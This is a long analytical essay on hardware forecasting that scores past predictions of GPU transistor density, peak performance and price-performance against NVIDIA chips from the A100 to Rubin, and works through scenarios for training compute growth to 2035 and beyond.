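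To forecast performance, the researchers fitted trends in core count and process size over time. The number of cores grew by 0.111 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, doubling every 2.7 years. Process size shrank by 0.063 OOM a year, halving every 4.8 years. Together these trends imply that performance grows by 0.919 × 0.111 + 0.397 × 0.063 = 0.127 OOM a year, doubling every 2.4 years. For record-setting GPUs, the researchers fitted separate trends to the smallest process sizes and the largest core counts, which imply that performance doubles every 2.69 years.

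The model has two limits, each given as a probability distribution. The smallest possible process size has a median of 1.5 nm, with almost all the probability between 0.7 and 3 nm. The smallest number of transistors a useful core can have has a median of about 1.35 million. The lowest number per core in the data was 600,000, and the lowest among GPUs used for machine learning was about 2.5 million.

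Each of 1,000 simulations draws a value for both limits and extends the trends until they reach those limits. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking in 2030. Designers then keep adding cores by building each from fewer transistors, until they reach the second limit in 2033. After that, performance is flat. Epoch AI concluded that top GPUs would reach their maximum performance, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32, between 2027 and 2035.

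A hand calculation roughly confirms the first date for a typical GPU. The trend puts its process size at about 9 nm in 2021. A drop from 9 to 1.5 nm is 0.78 OOM, which takes about 12 years at 0.063 OOM a year. This gives 2033, compared with 2034 in Epoch AI's simulations. Top GPUs reach 1.5 nm sooner because they start on smaller processes.

### What the equation measures

The equation explains 95% of the variation in performance, and the number of cores alone explains 93.6%. The number of cores was bound to explain most of it, because most GPUs' peak FP32 performance is proportional to the number of cores times the clock speed. Process size adds little, and probably mostly because it reflects differences in clock speed, since GPUs on newer processes tended to have higher clock speeds. Consistent with this, the H100 beats its prediction by more than the A100 does, and its clock is 40% faster.

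The coefficients do not show how much performance depends on shrinking transistors. Process size and the number of cores are correlated (−0.64) because smaller transistors make room for more cores. The equation holds the number of cores fixed, so it leaves out the main way smaller transistors improve performance. In the time trends, cores supply four-fifths of the growth in performance, but shrinking contributes more than the remaining fifth. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.68 years in the same data, almost exactly as fast as the number of cores. Epoch AI warns against interpreting the coefficients as causal.

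The forecast also relies on its least certain part, core counts, for most of its projected growth. The year of release explains only 41% of the variation in core counts, compared with 88% of the variation in process size.

Epoch AI gave several reasons for leaving die area out of its model. One was that cores had multiplied faster than transistors had shrunk, so core counts already reflected the growth of dies. Epoch AI compared a doubling time of 2.70 years for cores with a halving time of 3.23 years for the square of process size. But if process size halves every 4.76 years, its square halves in half that time, or 2.38 years. Over ten years the square would then fall 18-fold while cores grew 13-fold, leaving no extra growth in cores for larger dies to explain. Larger dies may still have contributed to the growth in cores, because node names exaggerate gains in density, but this comparison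 cannot show that the model accounts for them.

Epoch AI also used Pollack's rule to argue that even dies ten times larger would raise performance only about threefold. But that rule applies to enlarging a single core, not to adding more cores. Epoch AI's better reason for ignoring die area is that larger chips do little for performance per dollar.

### The predicted ceiling and the chips on sale

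The table compares the ceiling with NVIDIA's chips, in teraFLOP/s.

| | FP32, ordinary cores | 16-bit, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 16 | 125 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 990 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | about 80 | 2,500 |
| Rubin (2026) | – | about 4,000 |
| **Epoch AI's ceiling** | **100–1,000** | **not modelled** |

The model's FP32 predictions have been good so far. If performance had doubled every 2.69 years from the A100 on, it would have reached 71 teraFLOP/s in 2025, close to Blackwell Ultra's 80. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, reaches about 105 and has just entered the predicted range. The prediction of a plateau is still untested, since the earliest date for it is 2027.

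For AI, the ceiling was out of date before Epoch AI published it. The V100's tensor cores were already within the range in 2017, and the H100's reached the top of it in 2022. Rubin is four times above the top in 16-bit arithmetic and 35 times above it in the 4-bit format that NVIDIA offers for training. These figures don't contradict the model, which excludes tensor cores, but they show that its range was far too low to use as a limit on AI hardware.

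Hobbhahn later came to a similar view. He wrote that Epoch AI's companion study of price-performance, which covered 470 GPUs, had led him to believe that computing was improving more slowly than people thought. He now considers FP32 the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it misses tensor cores and shorter number formats, and he thinks effective growth has probably been faster than Moore's law. He added that the team knew about FP32's limitations at the time and should have stressed them more. The GPU model also uses FP32, so the same criticism applies to it.

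Chips have also developed differently from what the model predicts. Under its equation, a chip in the middle of the predicted range, at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would need about 75,000 cores on a 1.5 nm process. At 1.35 million transistors per core, it would have about 100 billion transistors. The B200 and Rubin each already have more than twice as many across two dies, although their transistors are not close to the assumed size limit.

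NVIDIA has not made its cores simpler either. If Blackwell Ultra runs at about the same clock speed as the H100, it has about 20,000 ordinary cores and about 10 million transistors per core, compared with 4.7 million per core for the H100. The extra transistors went mostly to other things, including tensor cores and the links between dies. FP32 performance could therefore level off around the predicted dates simply because makers prefer to use their silicon for AI arithmetic, and such a plateau would be weak evidence of physical limits.

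The model also predicts a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the median GPU. This is hard to accept as it stands, because it is higher than the ceiling for top GPUs, though the same physical limits apply to both. Epoch AI calls the result counterintuitive and attributes it to the median GPU's faster growth. The predicted ceiling must therefore depend partly on how fast each group was improving before 2021, not only on physics.

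The other is a conversion of the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming a chip lasts three years. Three years is about 95 million seconds, so a chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s does about 10²² operations in its lifetime. Epoch AI seems to have forgotten to divide by the price. For a $10,000 chip, the range would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

Epoch AI noted that the model leaves out stacked transistors, heat, and the possibility that designers might build cores from fewer transistors. Stacking has made no difference yet, because imec does not expect chips with stacked transistors until about 2033.

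### What other forecasters expected of density

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines assumed that FLOP/s per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a gain of six orders of magnitude by 2100. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the factors that Cotra thought could produce a 144-fold gain over roughly the first 20 years.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share (log scale) |
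|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3× | 22% |
| Chip designs for deep learning, including shorter number formats | 6× | 36% |
| Makers recover research costs over a longer time | 2× | 14% |
| Buyers use each chip for longer | 2× | 14% |
| Economies of scale and further specialisation | 2× | 14% |
| **Total** | **144×** | **100%** |

Cotra thus built in a severe slowdown in transistors, since a threefold gain in 20 years is one doubling every 12.6 years. That was far too low as a forecast of density, which tripled on NVIDIA's chips in the six years from the A100 to Rubin. It looks more reasonable as a forecast of transistors per dollar. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, compared NVIDIA's eight-GPU systems and found 1.9 million GPU transistors per dollar with the A100 and 1.8 million with the H100.

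The pseudonymous writer Veedrac took the opposite view in 2021. Veedrac plotted the density of leading chips over 50 years and found that it had doubled every 2.5 years, with no sign of a slowdown. Since so many earlier warnings about the end of Moore's law had been wrong, Veedrac argued that forecasters should expect the trend to continue unless they had unusually good evidence against it. The industry's roadmap at the time implied that GPUs could become about 20 times denser by around 2028, and Veedrac thought stacking might raise that to 100 times.

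At Veedrac's rate, density would have risen 5.3-fold between the A100 and Rubin instead of 3.1-fold. A 20-fold gain by 2028 would now require roughly another fivefold increase in two years. Reviewing the forecast in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac conceded "a stark lack of progress". TSMC's 3 nm processes had made the densest chips only about 35% denser, largely because on-chip memory had stopped shrinking, and Veedrac regretted underestimating that problem. Veedrac did not give up on the trend entirely, noting that density had often fallen about as far below the trend line just before a major new process, and that no chips made on TSMC's 2 nm process were yet on sale.

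Constantin expected ordinary transistor shrinking to end in less than a decade because of thermal noise and the limits of lithography. But she thought stacking and advanced packaging would raise density at least tenfold by 2030, and perhaps tenfold again in the 2030s. Density rose 2.1-fold from the H100 to Rubin. Reaching the first tenfold gain by 2030 would require a further increase of almost fivefold, while TSMC plans only about a 20% gain over its 2 nm process by 2028.

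Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on the chipmakers' own plans. TSMC had promised that its N3E process would be 30% denser than N5 and that N2 would add more than 10%, a little over 40% in total. They treated such plans as a best case, because chipmakers often miss their targets but do not beat them. They noted that even Apple's A14 phone chip had reached only 78% of the density TSMC claimed for N5, whereas chips on earlier processes had reached at least 91%.

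They were about right on TSMC's processes. The company's later whole-chip figures come to a density gain of about 50% over the two steps. But NVIDIA more than doubled the density of its GPUs when it moved from a 4 nm process to a 3 nm one, because its engineers also packed the circuits more tightly. A forecast of GPU density based on the foundry's figures would have been too low.

Epoch AI's model erred in the other direction. NVIDIA's node names, the model's input, fell from 7 nm for the A100 to 3 nm for Rubin, halving every 4.9 years, almost exactly on the model's trend. If those names were physical lengths, density would have risen 5.4-fold, but node names no longer tracked density.

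### What they expected of performance

Heim expected performance to grow faster than density because of specialised chips. He borrowed the idea of a fast lane and a slow lane from Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth. If many customers need the same calculation, a company can afford to design a chip for it, and that application moves into the fast lane. Bitcoin mining, for example, now runs on chips that are orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose processors. Applications with few users or very mixed calculations stay in the slow lane, on general-purpose processors.

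Heim thought that AI belonged in the fast lane but was unsure how far it would go, because AI developers keep changing their calculations, whereas a Bitcoin miner repeats a fixed one. He gave no growth rate, so only the direction of his forecast can be checked, and it was correct. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic rose 13-fold from the A100 to Rubin, and dividing that by the gain in density leaves a factor of about four. The second die contributed a factor of about two, and clock speed and design together contributed only the other factor of two. The evidence for Heim's argument is much stronger if one also counts the gains from shorter number formats.

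Heim expected hardware to get cheaper if chip designs stopped improving, because makers would produce the same chips for longer. Launch prices have risen, but makers have kept replacing their designs, so this prediction is untested.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders began their forecast of performance per dollar with the step from the A100 to the H100. They attributed its gain fairly evenly to density, clock speed and operations per transistor per cycle, and expected gains from the first two to slow. They saw the most room for improvement in design, where repeating the latest gain of 50% every three years would produce about a sevenfold improvement in 15 years, though they expected diminishing returns there too. One reason was that Google's TPU v4 and NVIDIA's A100, designed by different teams for the same generation of manufacturing, were almost equally efficient, which suggested that designers were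 running out of ideas.

Since then, nearly the reverse has happened. The gain in 16-bit performance from the H100 to Rubin came entirely from density, which kept growing at about the same yearly rate, and from a second die. Their breakdown had no term for silicon area, which the second die increased.

The comparison behind their forecast also overstates the earlier slowdown. They found that FLOP/s per dollar rose 4.1-fold from the V100 to the A100 but only 2.1-fold from the A100 to the H100. Their A100 and H100 figures assume sparsity, which the V100 did not support. Without sparsity, the first gain falls to about 2.1-fold, about the same as the second. Growth in transistors per dollar did slow sharply, from 2.1-fold between the V100 and A100 to none between the A100 and H100.

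Their overall forecast has held up better than its parts. They projected growth of about 27% a year, or 38-fold over 15 years, with a range of 10- to 100-fold. They gave a 98% chance of at least a tenfold gain and a 48% chance of at least a hundredfold gain. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that FLOP per dollar has been improving about 35% a year. At that rate, FLOP per dollar would rise 90-fold in 15 years, near the top of their range.

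Cotra's forecast was closer still. She predicted a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% a year, which gives a 4.0-fold gain over five years, compared with 4.5-fold at Redwood Research's rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, also judges this part of her forecast pretty close. She was less accurate about the factors behind the total, since transistors contributed more to the gain than she allowed for and prices did not fall as she had expected.

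Veedrac had argued that performance on AI workloads would grow as transistors became denser. Performance grew so much faster than density that the review calls this claim impossible to judge. The review attributes part of the growth to chips that devote many of their transistors to systolic arrays.

Energy efficiency gave a clearer test. In reply to Veedrac's essay, Jacob Cannell put a 65% chance on a tenfold gain in operations per joule by 2028 and a 10% chance on a hundredfold gain. Veedrac was more pessimistic. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* puts the gain so far at about 2.9-fold for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, based on an AI model's estimate, and projects a gain of about eightfold by 2028. NVIDIA's ratings support the 2.9-fold figure for 16-bit arithmetic, since the B200 does 2.9 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as the A100. Cannell's tenfold gain is therefore still possible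 but looks slightly too high.

Constantin gave scenarios for the peak speed of a single GPU. In one, stacking keeps Moore's law going until 2040, and speed rises by five orders of magnitude from 2022. In a more pessimistic one, speed rises by two orders of magnitude by 2030 and then stops rising. She describes the first as growth from nearly a teraFLOP/s to hundreds of exaFLOP/s, which would be eight orders of magnitude. She probably meant a petaFLOP/s (1,000 teraFLOP/s), which is about the H100's 16-bit speed and would make the increase five orders of magnitude.

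Measured by 16-bit performance, even her pessimistic scenario was too optimistic about the years before 2030. It projected a 100-fold gain in eight years, equivalent to tenfold in four. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit performance rose only fourfold in four years, and at that rate it would be 16 times the H100's by 2030. If a shorter format counts as progress, her scenario was far too low, because Rubin's 4-bit training speed is 35 times the H100's 16-bit speed.

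### A forecast limited by memory

Constantin also considered a scenario in which memory bandwidth limits training. She reported that over the previous 20 years, peak FLOP/s had grown 90,000-fold and memory bandwidth only 30-fold. Training runs already took months, and about 40% of that time went to moving data. She reasoned that if developers would not accept much longer runs, training computation could grow only about as fast as bandwidth. She put the limit at threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. These limits are close to a straight extrapolation of the bandwidth trend, since 30-fold growth in 20 years is 18.5% a year, which gives 3.3-fold in seven years and 18-fold in 17.

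Bandwidth has grown much faster than that. It rose by a factor of up to 6.6 in the four years from the H100 to Rubin. Constantin knew that high-bandwidth memory could raise bandwidth faster than the long-term trend, because it has many more connections to the processor. She doubted that it would, partly because stacks of more than 12 layers might overheat. Her other reason was the price, about $120 a gigabyte for the most advanced kind compared with $3 for ordinary memory, but AI companies turned out to be willing to pay it.

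The limit also had a weakness unrelated to faster memory, because each accelerator has its own memory and a company that buys twice as many gets twice the total bandwidth. The chips then have to exchange more data with one another, and Constantin was right that this lowers the share of their peak performance that they reach. But this second limit depends on the network between chips rather than on how fast each one reads its own memory.

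But she expected growth to return to the scenarios based on peak FLOP/s if improvements such as FlashAttention loosened the memory limit tenfold or more. FlashAttention, which reduces how often a model accesses memory, had tripled the training speed of GPT-2, an early language model.

### Density and performance scored separately

| Forecast | Density | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Far too low, if her threefold gain means density | Close, per dollar |
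| Veedrac (2021) | Too high | Right that it would keep growing, too cautious about the pace |
| *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) | No forecast | Right that it would outpace density |
| Epoch AI (2022) | Too high, if node names are read as lengths | Close in FP32, no forecast for tensor cores |
| Constantin (2023), peak-speed scenarios | Probably too high | Too high in 16-bit, too low if shorter formats count |
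| Constantin (2023), memory-limited case | – | Too low |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) | About right for TSMC's processes, too low for GPUs | Slightly low, per dollar |

Cotra and Veedrac made opposite mistakes about density, but both were roughly right to expect performance to keep growing. Epoch AI overestimated density and still forecast FP32 performance well. A good density forecast would not have been enough to predict performance, because the second die and the shorter number formats had little to do with density. The closest forecasts of performance per dollar came from Cotra and from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. In both cases, they chose a rate near the measured trend and used the separate factors mainly to judge whether it could continue.

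Errors about hardware mattered less than other errors for the questions these forecasters cared about most. Cotra's report predicted human-level AI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten no longer considers that date plausible and traces most of the error to algorithms. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates are nearer 200%. Over five years, that is a 65-fold error, while her error on FLOP per dollar comes to about 12%. She had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least.

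Hobbhahn raised a related objection to Cotra's model, according to Astral Codex Ten. She used single values for how quickly computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, but he thought she should have used probability distributions that change over time. As a result, the model was too confident and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

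Hardware mattered just as little to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conclusion. They estimated a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work at human cost by 2043, by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. One step is that running such an AI becomes cheap enough. They thought this would take a gain of about five orders of magnitude, of which better hardware would supply one or two. The rest would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than they estimate the human brain performs.

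They gave the cost step a probability of 16%. In their table, that probability is 10% if hardware improves exactly tenfold and 20% if it improves exactly 100-fold. Even if they had been certain of the 100-fold gain, their final estimate would have risen only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

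## How far a forecast should be lowered

Between the A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026, transistor density on NVIDIA's leading GPUs grew by only 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, while their peak 16-bit performance grew by 0.18. A forecast that extends this performance trend already reflects slow density growth, because both rates come from the same chips, so lowering the forecast further because density has slowed would count the slowdown twice.

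### The double-counting argument

The mistake is easy to make because people usually compare density growth with Moore's law. A forecaster should instead compare it with density growth in the years that the performance trend covers, and do the same for silicon area, clock frequency and operations per transistor per cycle. With growth in OOMs a year:

**change in forecast = years ahead × sum over the four factors of (expected growth − growth in the years covered)**

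If density grows by only 0.04 OOM a year until 2035, the rate in imec's roadmap for logic, it will grow 0.11 OOM a year slower than a two-year doubling, but only 0.04 slower than it did from the A100 to Rubin. Over nine years, the first difference would lower a forecast almost tenfold, and the second would lower it by a factor of 2.3. A forecast that extends the trend from the A100 to Rubin should be lowered only by the factor of 2.3, because that trend already includes the rest of the slowdown.

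Longer trends reflect only part of the slowdown. Suppose a trend covers 2008 to 2026, and density grew by 0.15 OOM a year for the first twelve years and 0.08 for the last six. If density continues to grow at 0.08, the forecaster should deduct two-thirds of the difference between the two rates, because density grew at the old rate for two-thirds of the period. Trends that start just after 2005, such as Prather's, also need a partial deduction because they include about a decade of fast density growth.

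The main reply to the double-counting argument is that the performance trend also includes gains that may not recur. From the A100 to Rubin, a second die, a faster clock and larger tensor cores together multiplied performance by about four. If those gains stop, the old trend will be too high even if density keeps growing at the same slow rate. The forecast should then be lowered, but by how much depends on the gains that stop, not on the gap between density and Moore's law.

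To lower the trend, a forecaster has to name a factor behind it, show how fast that factor grew in the years covered, and give a reason to expect slower growth. Keeping the trend requires showing both that the slowdown is already in the data and that chipmakers can go on adding silicon and improving designs at the same rate. Raising the forecast requires a new source of growth, in products that chipmakers can manufacture, cool and sell before the forecast period ends.

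Veedrac's 2021 essay, *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, urges caution about any new warning that lacks "qualitatively better justification" than the earlier false alarms. The stall in memory-cell scaling and the chipmakers' own modest plans provide that justification for density, but they are not enough to justify lowering a performance forecast by the same amount.

### Three cases to 2035

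The table extends Rubin's 16-bit peak of about 4 petaFLOP/s by nine years under three sets of assumptions. The assumed rates are illustrations, not predictions. The measured column uses an assumed clock speed for Rubin of about 1.8 GHz, the same as the H100's, to separate the effects of clock speed and design. Density means transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint, so stacking layers raises it.

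| OOMs per year | Measured, 2020–2026 | Other gains continue | Other gains fade | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Silicon area | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Clock frequency | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Operations per transistor per cycle | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| **Peak performance** | **0.18** | **0.14** | **0.07** | **0.12** |
| Gain, 2026–2035 | 42× | 18× | 4.3× | 12× |
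| Peak in 2035 (petaFLOP/s) | 167 | 73 | 17 | 48 |
| Gain per square millimetre | 15× | 6.5× | 2.3× | 6.5× |

If the other gains continue, only density falls short of the measured trend, and the forecast comes down by a factor of 2.3. The package of 2035 would hold five or six full-size dies, which is plausible given the size of the packages TSMC plans for 2027. Clock speed would also have to reach about 2.7 GHz and operations per transistor per cycle would have to nearly double, which is harder to defend because clock speed and design together added nothing between the H100 and Rubin.

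If the other gains fade, the package grows to just under four dies, and clock speed and design add nothing more. Performance then rises 4.3-fold, about a tenth of the gain the measured trend implies. A forecaster who subtracted the whole gap between Moore's law and imec's roadmap from the measured trend would also get 4.3-fold, but by double counting. A forecast that low would be defensible only with evidence that gains from area, clock speed and design will slow as well.

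The stacking case combines imec's planned density gain with four added tiers of transistors by 2035, which is close to the schedule in the 2022 industry roadmap. It also assumes that designers lower clock speeds by a third to limit heat. Performance then rises 12-fold, almost three times as much as without stacking but still below the measured trend, because the other gains fade in this case too. The schedule looks optimistic now that imec plans its first stacked transistors for about 2033. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac calls stacking "still too speculative to judge".

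The last row of the table is a better guide to price-performance, since buyers pay for the extra silicon in a larger package. If the cost per square millimetre stays constant, price-performance grows 23% a year when the other gains continue and 10% when they fade. The stacking case also comes to 23%, but that assumes the extra tiers cost nothing, so actual growth would be lower.

### From peak performance to total computation

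Slower chip improvement reduces total computation less than these cases suggest, as long as developers keep spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, gives current growth rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
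| Cost of training | 3.5× | – |
| Computation used to train frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |

The price-performance figure covers chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 and has a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66% a year. Epoch AI divides the computing power sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on it. It measures computing power as Total Processing Performance, which does not rise merely because chips switch to a shorter number format.

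Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Over four years, it would grow 1.3-fold at the slow rate, 4.9-fold at the average rate of 49% a year, and 16-fold at the fast rate. The three years of data include only one such change of chip generation, which is too few to tell whether the average rate will last.

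A longer comparison also gives 49% a year. By Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. This comparison too overstates the underlying growth rate, because the P100 had no tensor cores and the increase includes the one-off gain from introducing them.

Prices also depend on who makes the chip. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' prices while other companies pay NVIDIA's margin. If more spending went to custom chips, average price-performance could rise without any improvement in technology.

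Suppose price-performance growth falls from 1.49-fold to 1.2-fold a year, about the rate Coyle and Hampton measured for GPUs after 2015, while spending and training time grow as before. Training computation then grows

**5 × 1.2 ÷ 1.49 = 4.0-fold a year**

After four years, the largest training runs use (1.2 ÷ 1.49)⁴ = 42% of the computation originally expected. They reach the level expected for year four about seven months late.

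The delay depends on how fast spending grows, but the 42% does not. The table applies the same hardware slowdown to three rates of total growth.

| Growth before the slowdown | Growth after it | Computation after four years | Delay in reaching the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year (frontier training) | 4.0× | 42% | 7 months |
| 2.5× a year (new AI chips sold) | 2.0× | 42% | 15 months |
| 1.49× a year (constant spending) | 1.2× | 42% | 4.7 years |

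These figures are rough because the growth rates cover different periods and count different things. Multiplying the 3.5-fold growth in training costs by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed 5, but the match is partly luck. The figure for chips sold counts 8-bit operations, as explained in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and doesn't measure how much of that computing power is used for training.

Training computation cannot keep growing twice as fast as the computing power of new chips. If it did, the share of new computing power used by the largest training runs would double every year, rising 32-fold in five years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole, which would help explain why training computation has outgrown chips so far. Once their share stops rising, the 15-month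 delay becomes more relevant.

Growth in new chips may be slowing. It was about sixfold in 2023 and then fell to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further decline, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The data include no Rubin chips because NVIDIA had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

Training compute growth could slow more if training runs stop getting longer than if price-performance improves more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Once runs reach their economic limit, expected around 2027, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year, a larger reduction than from cutting price-performance growth to 1.2-fold a year.

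### When spending stops growing fast

If budgets levelled off, better chips would supply most of the growth in training computation. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimated how sharply growth could slow. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on roughly 24,000 A100s. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the total speed of the GPT-4 system, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year.

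Most of that growth came from higher spending. Nesov estimated that the cost of the largest training system was rising 2.35-fold a year, which would take it to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The 2028 figure seemed barely plausible, and the 2030 figure seemed out of reach unless AI became far more useful commercially by then.

If the $140 billion systems appear on schedule, the speed of the largest system rises about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If spending then stays flat, further growth comes only from better price-performance, which Nesov estimated improves 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

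At 1.2-fold growth a year, that second 2,000-fold increase would take 42 years instead of 22 or 23, a delay of almost two decades. If training computation were still growing fivefold a year, though, cutting price-performance growth from 1.49-fold to 1.2-fold would delay a 2,000-fold gain by only nine months. A modest error about hardware can therefore have little effect on a forecast for 2030 but a very large effect on one for 2050.

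Commenters on the post thought the slowdown might be milder because chip prices include large profits, and competition could force NVIDIA to cut its margin if spending stopped rising. Nesov replied that even removing 60% of the cost of a training system would shorten the 22.5 years by only 2.8, because prices can fall to the cost of production only once. A later comment put NVIDIA's margin at about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, which would make the reduction even smaller.

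Another objection is that price-performance could stall. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if spending on chips levels off, research budgets may too. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of density takes more research effort than the last, which supports this concern. One commenter suggested that sales of phones and other devices could fund enough research to keep density growing. Nesov thought that the research paid for by the current boom might not show its full effect until the 2030s. Neither possibility guarantees 1.4-fold growth, which Nesov treats as a starting point for adjustment.

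Spending has not levelled off yet. The research firm TechInsights projects that the four largest US cloud companies will make about $718 billion in capital investments in 2026, after growth of 48% a year since 2022 (Silicon Semiconductor, *AI investment expected to drive semiconductor industry past 2 trillion by 2027*). Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*).

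However, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the large cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they can increase spending only if they borrow, raise money from investors, draw down savings or earn more.

### Counting chip area instead of dollars

One commenter on Nesov's post proposed an accounting that leaves out prices:

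**training computation = FLOP/s per mm² × mm² of AI chips produced × share used in the run × training time**

This is useful for questions about density because a second die in the package counts as more chip production, and only denser or better-designed silicon counts as hardware progress. For the next few years, the commenter estimated yearly growth of 1.35-fold in speed per square millimetre, 1.65-fold in chip production and 1.5-fold in the share used by one developer. Multiplied together, these give 3.3-fold yearly growth, close to Nesov's 3.55-fold.

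The share cannot rise forever, and production would slow if investment did. For the decades after 2028, the commenter assumed that production would grow 1.3-fold a year and speed per square millimetre 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold a year in total. Nesov revised the spending-based forecast to allow for budgets rising about 1.1-fold a year. The revised forecast had almost the same total growth and brought the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

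The commenter's figure of 1.2-fold a year is close to the 23% a year in the case where other gains continue. Replacing it with the 10% a year from the case where those gains fade would make total growth 1.43-fold a year, and a 2,000-fold increase would take 21 years instead of 17. The difference is smaller than under flat spending because makers keep producing more silicon.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses the same 1.35-fold and 1.65-fold rates to project the world's supply of AI computing power. Dean expected Rubin to reach 6 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, six times the H100's speed, and attributed a factor of 2.4 to larger silicon area, leaving a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over three years.

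Rubin reached about 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If its dies are as large as the H100's, 16-bit speed per square millimetre has doubled in four years, which is 19% a year instead of 35%. But Dean also uses Total Processing Performance, which counts bits as well as operations, and NVIDIA favoured 4-bit arithmetic in Rubin. By that measure, Rubin's 4-bit training speed gives a 4.4-fold gain per square millimetre, or 45% a year. Whether Dean was too optimistic therefore depends on whether developers can train with 4-bit numbers.

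Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production through 2027. Epoch AI later identified the same two bottlenecks in 2025. After 2027, Dean expected AI chips to take up so much of TSMC's most advanced capacity that growth in production would slow to about 1.25-fold a year. Chip efficiency would then account for 57% of the growth in total computing power on a logarithmic scale, up from 37%, even if it improved no faster than before.

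*Compute Forecast*, from the newer scenario project Europe 2031, likewise projects that growth in AI computing capacity will fall from about 2.2-fold a year in 2026 to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because there are too few EUV lithography machines. It measures capacity in gigawatts, so improvements in performance per watt would add to that growth. If efficiency keeps doubling every three years, or 1.26-fold a year, computing performance would grow about 1.6-fold in 2031, with about half of that growth coming from better chips.

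Estimates of how many chips the industry can make differ widely. Europe 2031 forecasts that capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, an average increase of roughly 60 gigawatts a year. The energy consultancy Enverus expects production of 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Enverus assumes AI will use about 30% of the world's EUV capacity by then, whereas Europe 2031 checks its forecast against what 50% could produce.

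More money would relieve these limits only slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that Meta's Hyperion data centre will take four to five years. A developer who learns in 2028 that chips are improving more slowly than expected could not fully compensate with extra factories before 2030.

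### AI-aided chip design

AI could also speed up hardware progress directly. In the four-factor identity, better design tools would mainly raise operations per transistor per cycle, and could raise density a little by packing circuits more tightly. They cannot shrink the smallest memory cell a factory can print. AI would have to help with materials and manufacturing research to do that, and the results would reach customers only after factories adopted them.

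Dean expected leading AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, but thought this would improve the average chip only slightly. Its efficiency would reach 2.4 times the H100's instead of 2.2 times, mostly because of chips specialised for inference. Dean expected most automated research to go into other work, and thought gains in chip efficiency were getting harder to find.

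A 9% improvement of this kind would make a given level of computation available less than three weeks earlier while training computation grows fivefold a year, or about three months earlier if growth fell to 1.4-fold. Dean's estimate is a judgement made in April 2025, and AI could prove much more helpful. But to offset the fading of the other gains in the nine-year illustration, design tools would have to raise operations per transistor per cycle about fourfold by 2035. All design changes from the A100 to Rubin together raised it only about 1.6-fold in 16-bit arithmetic.
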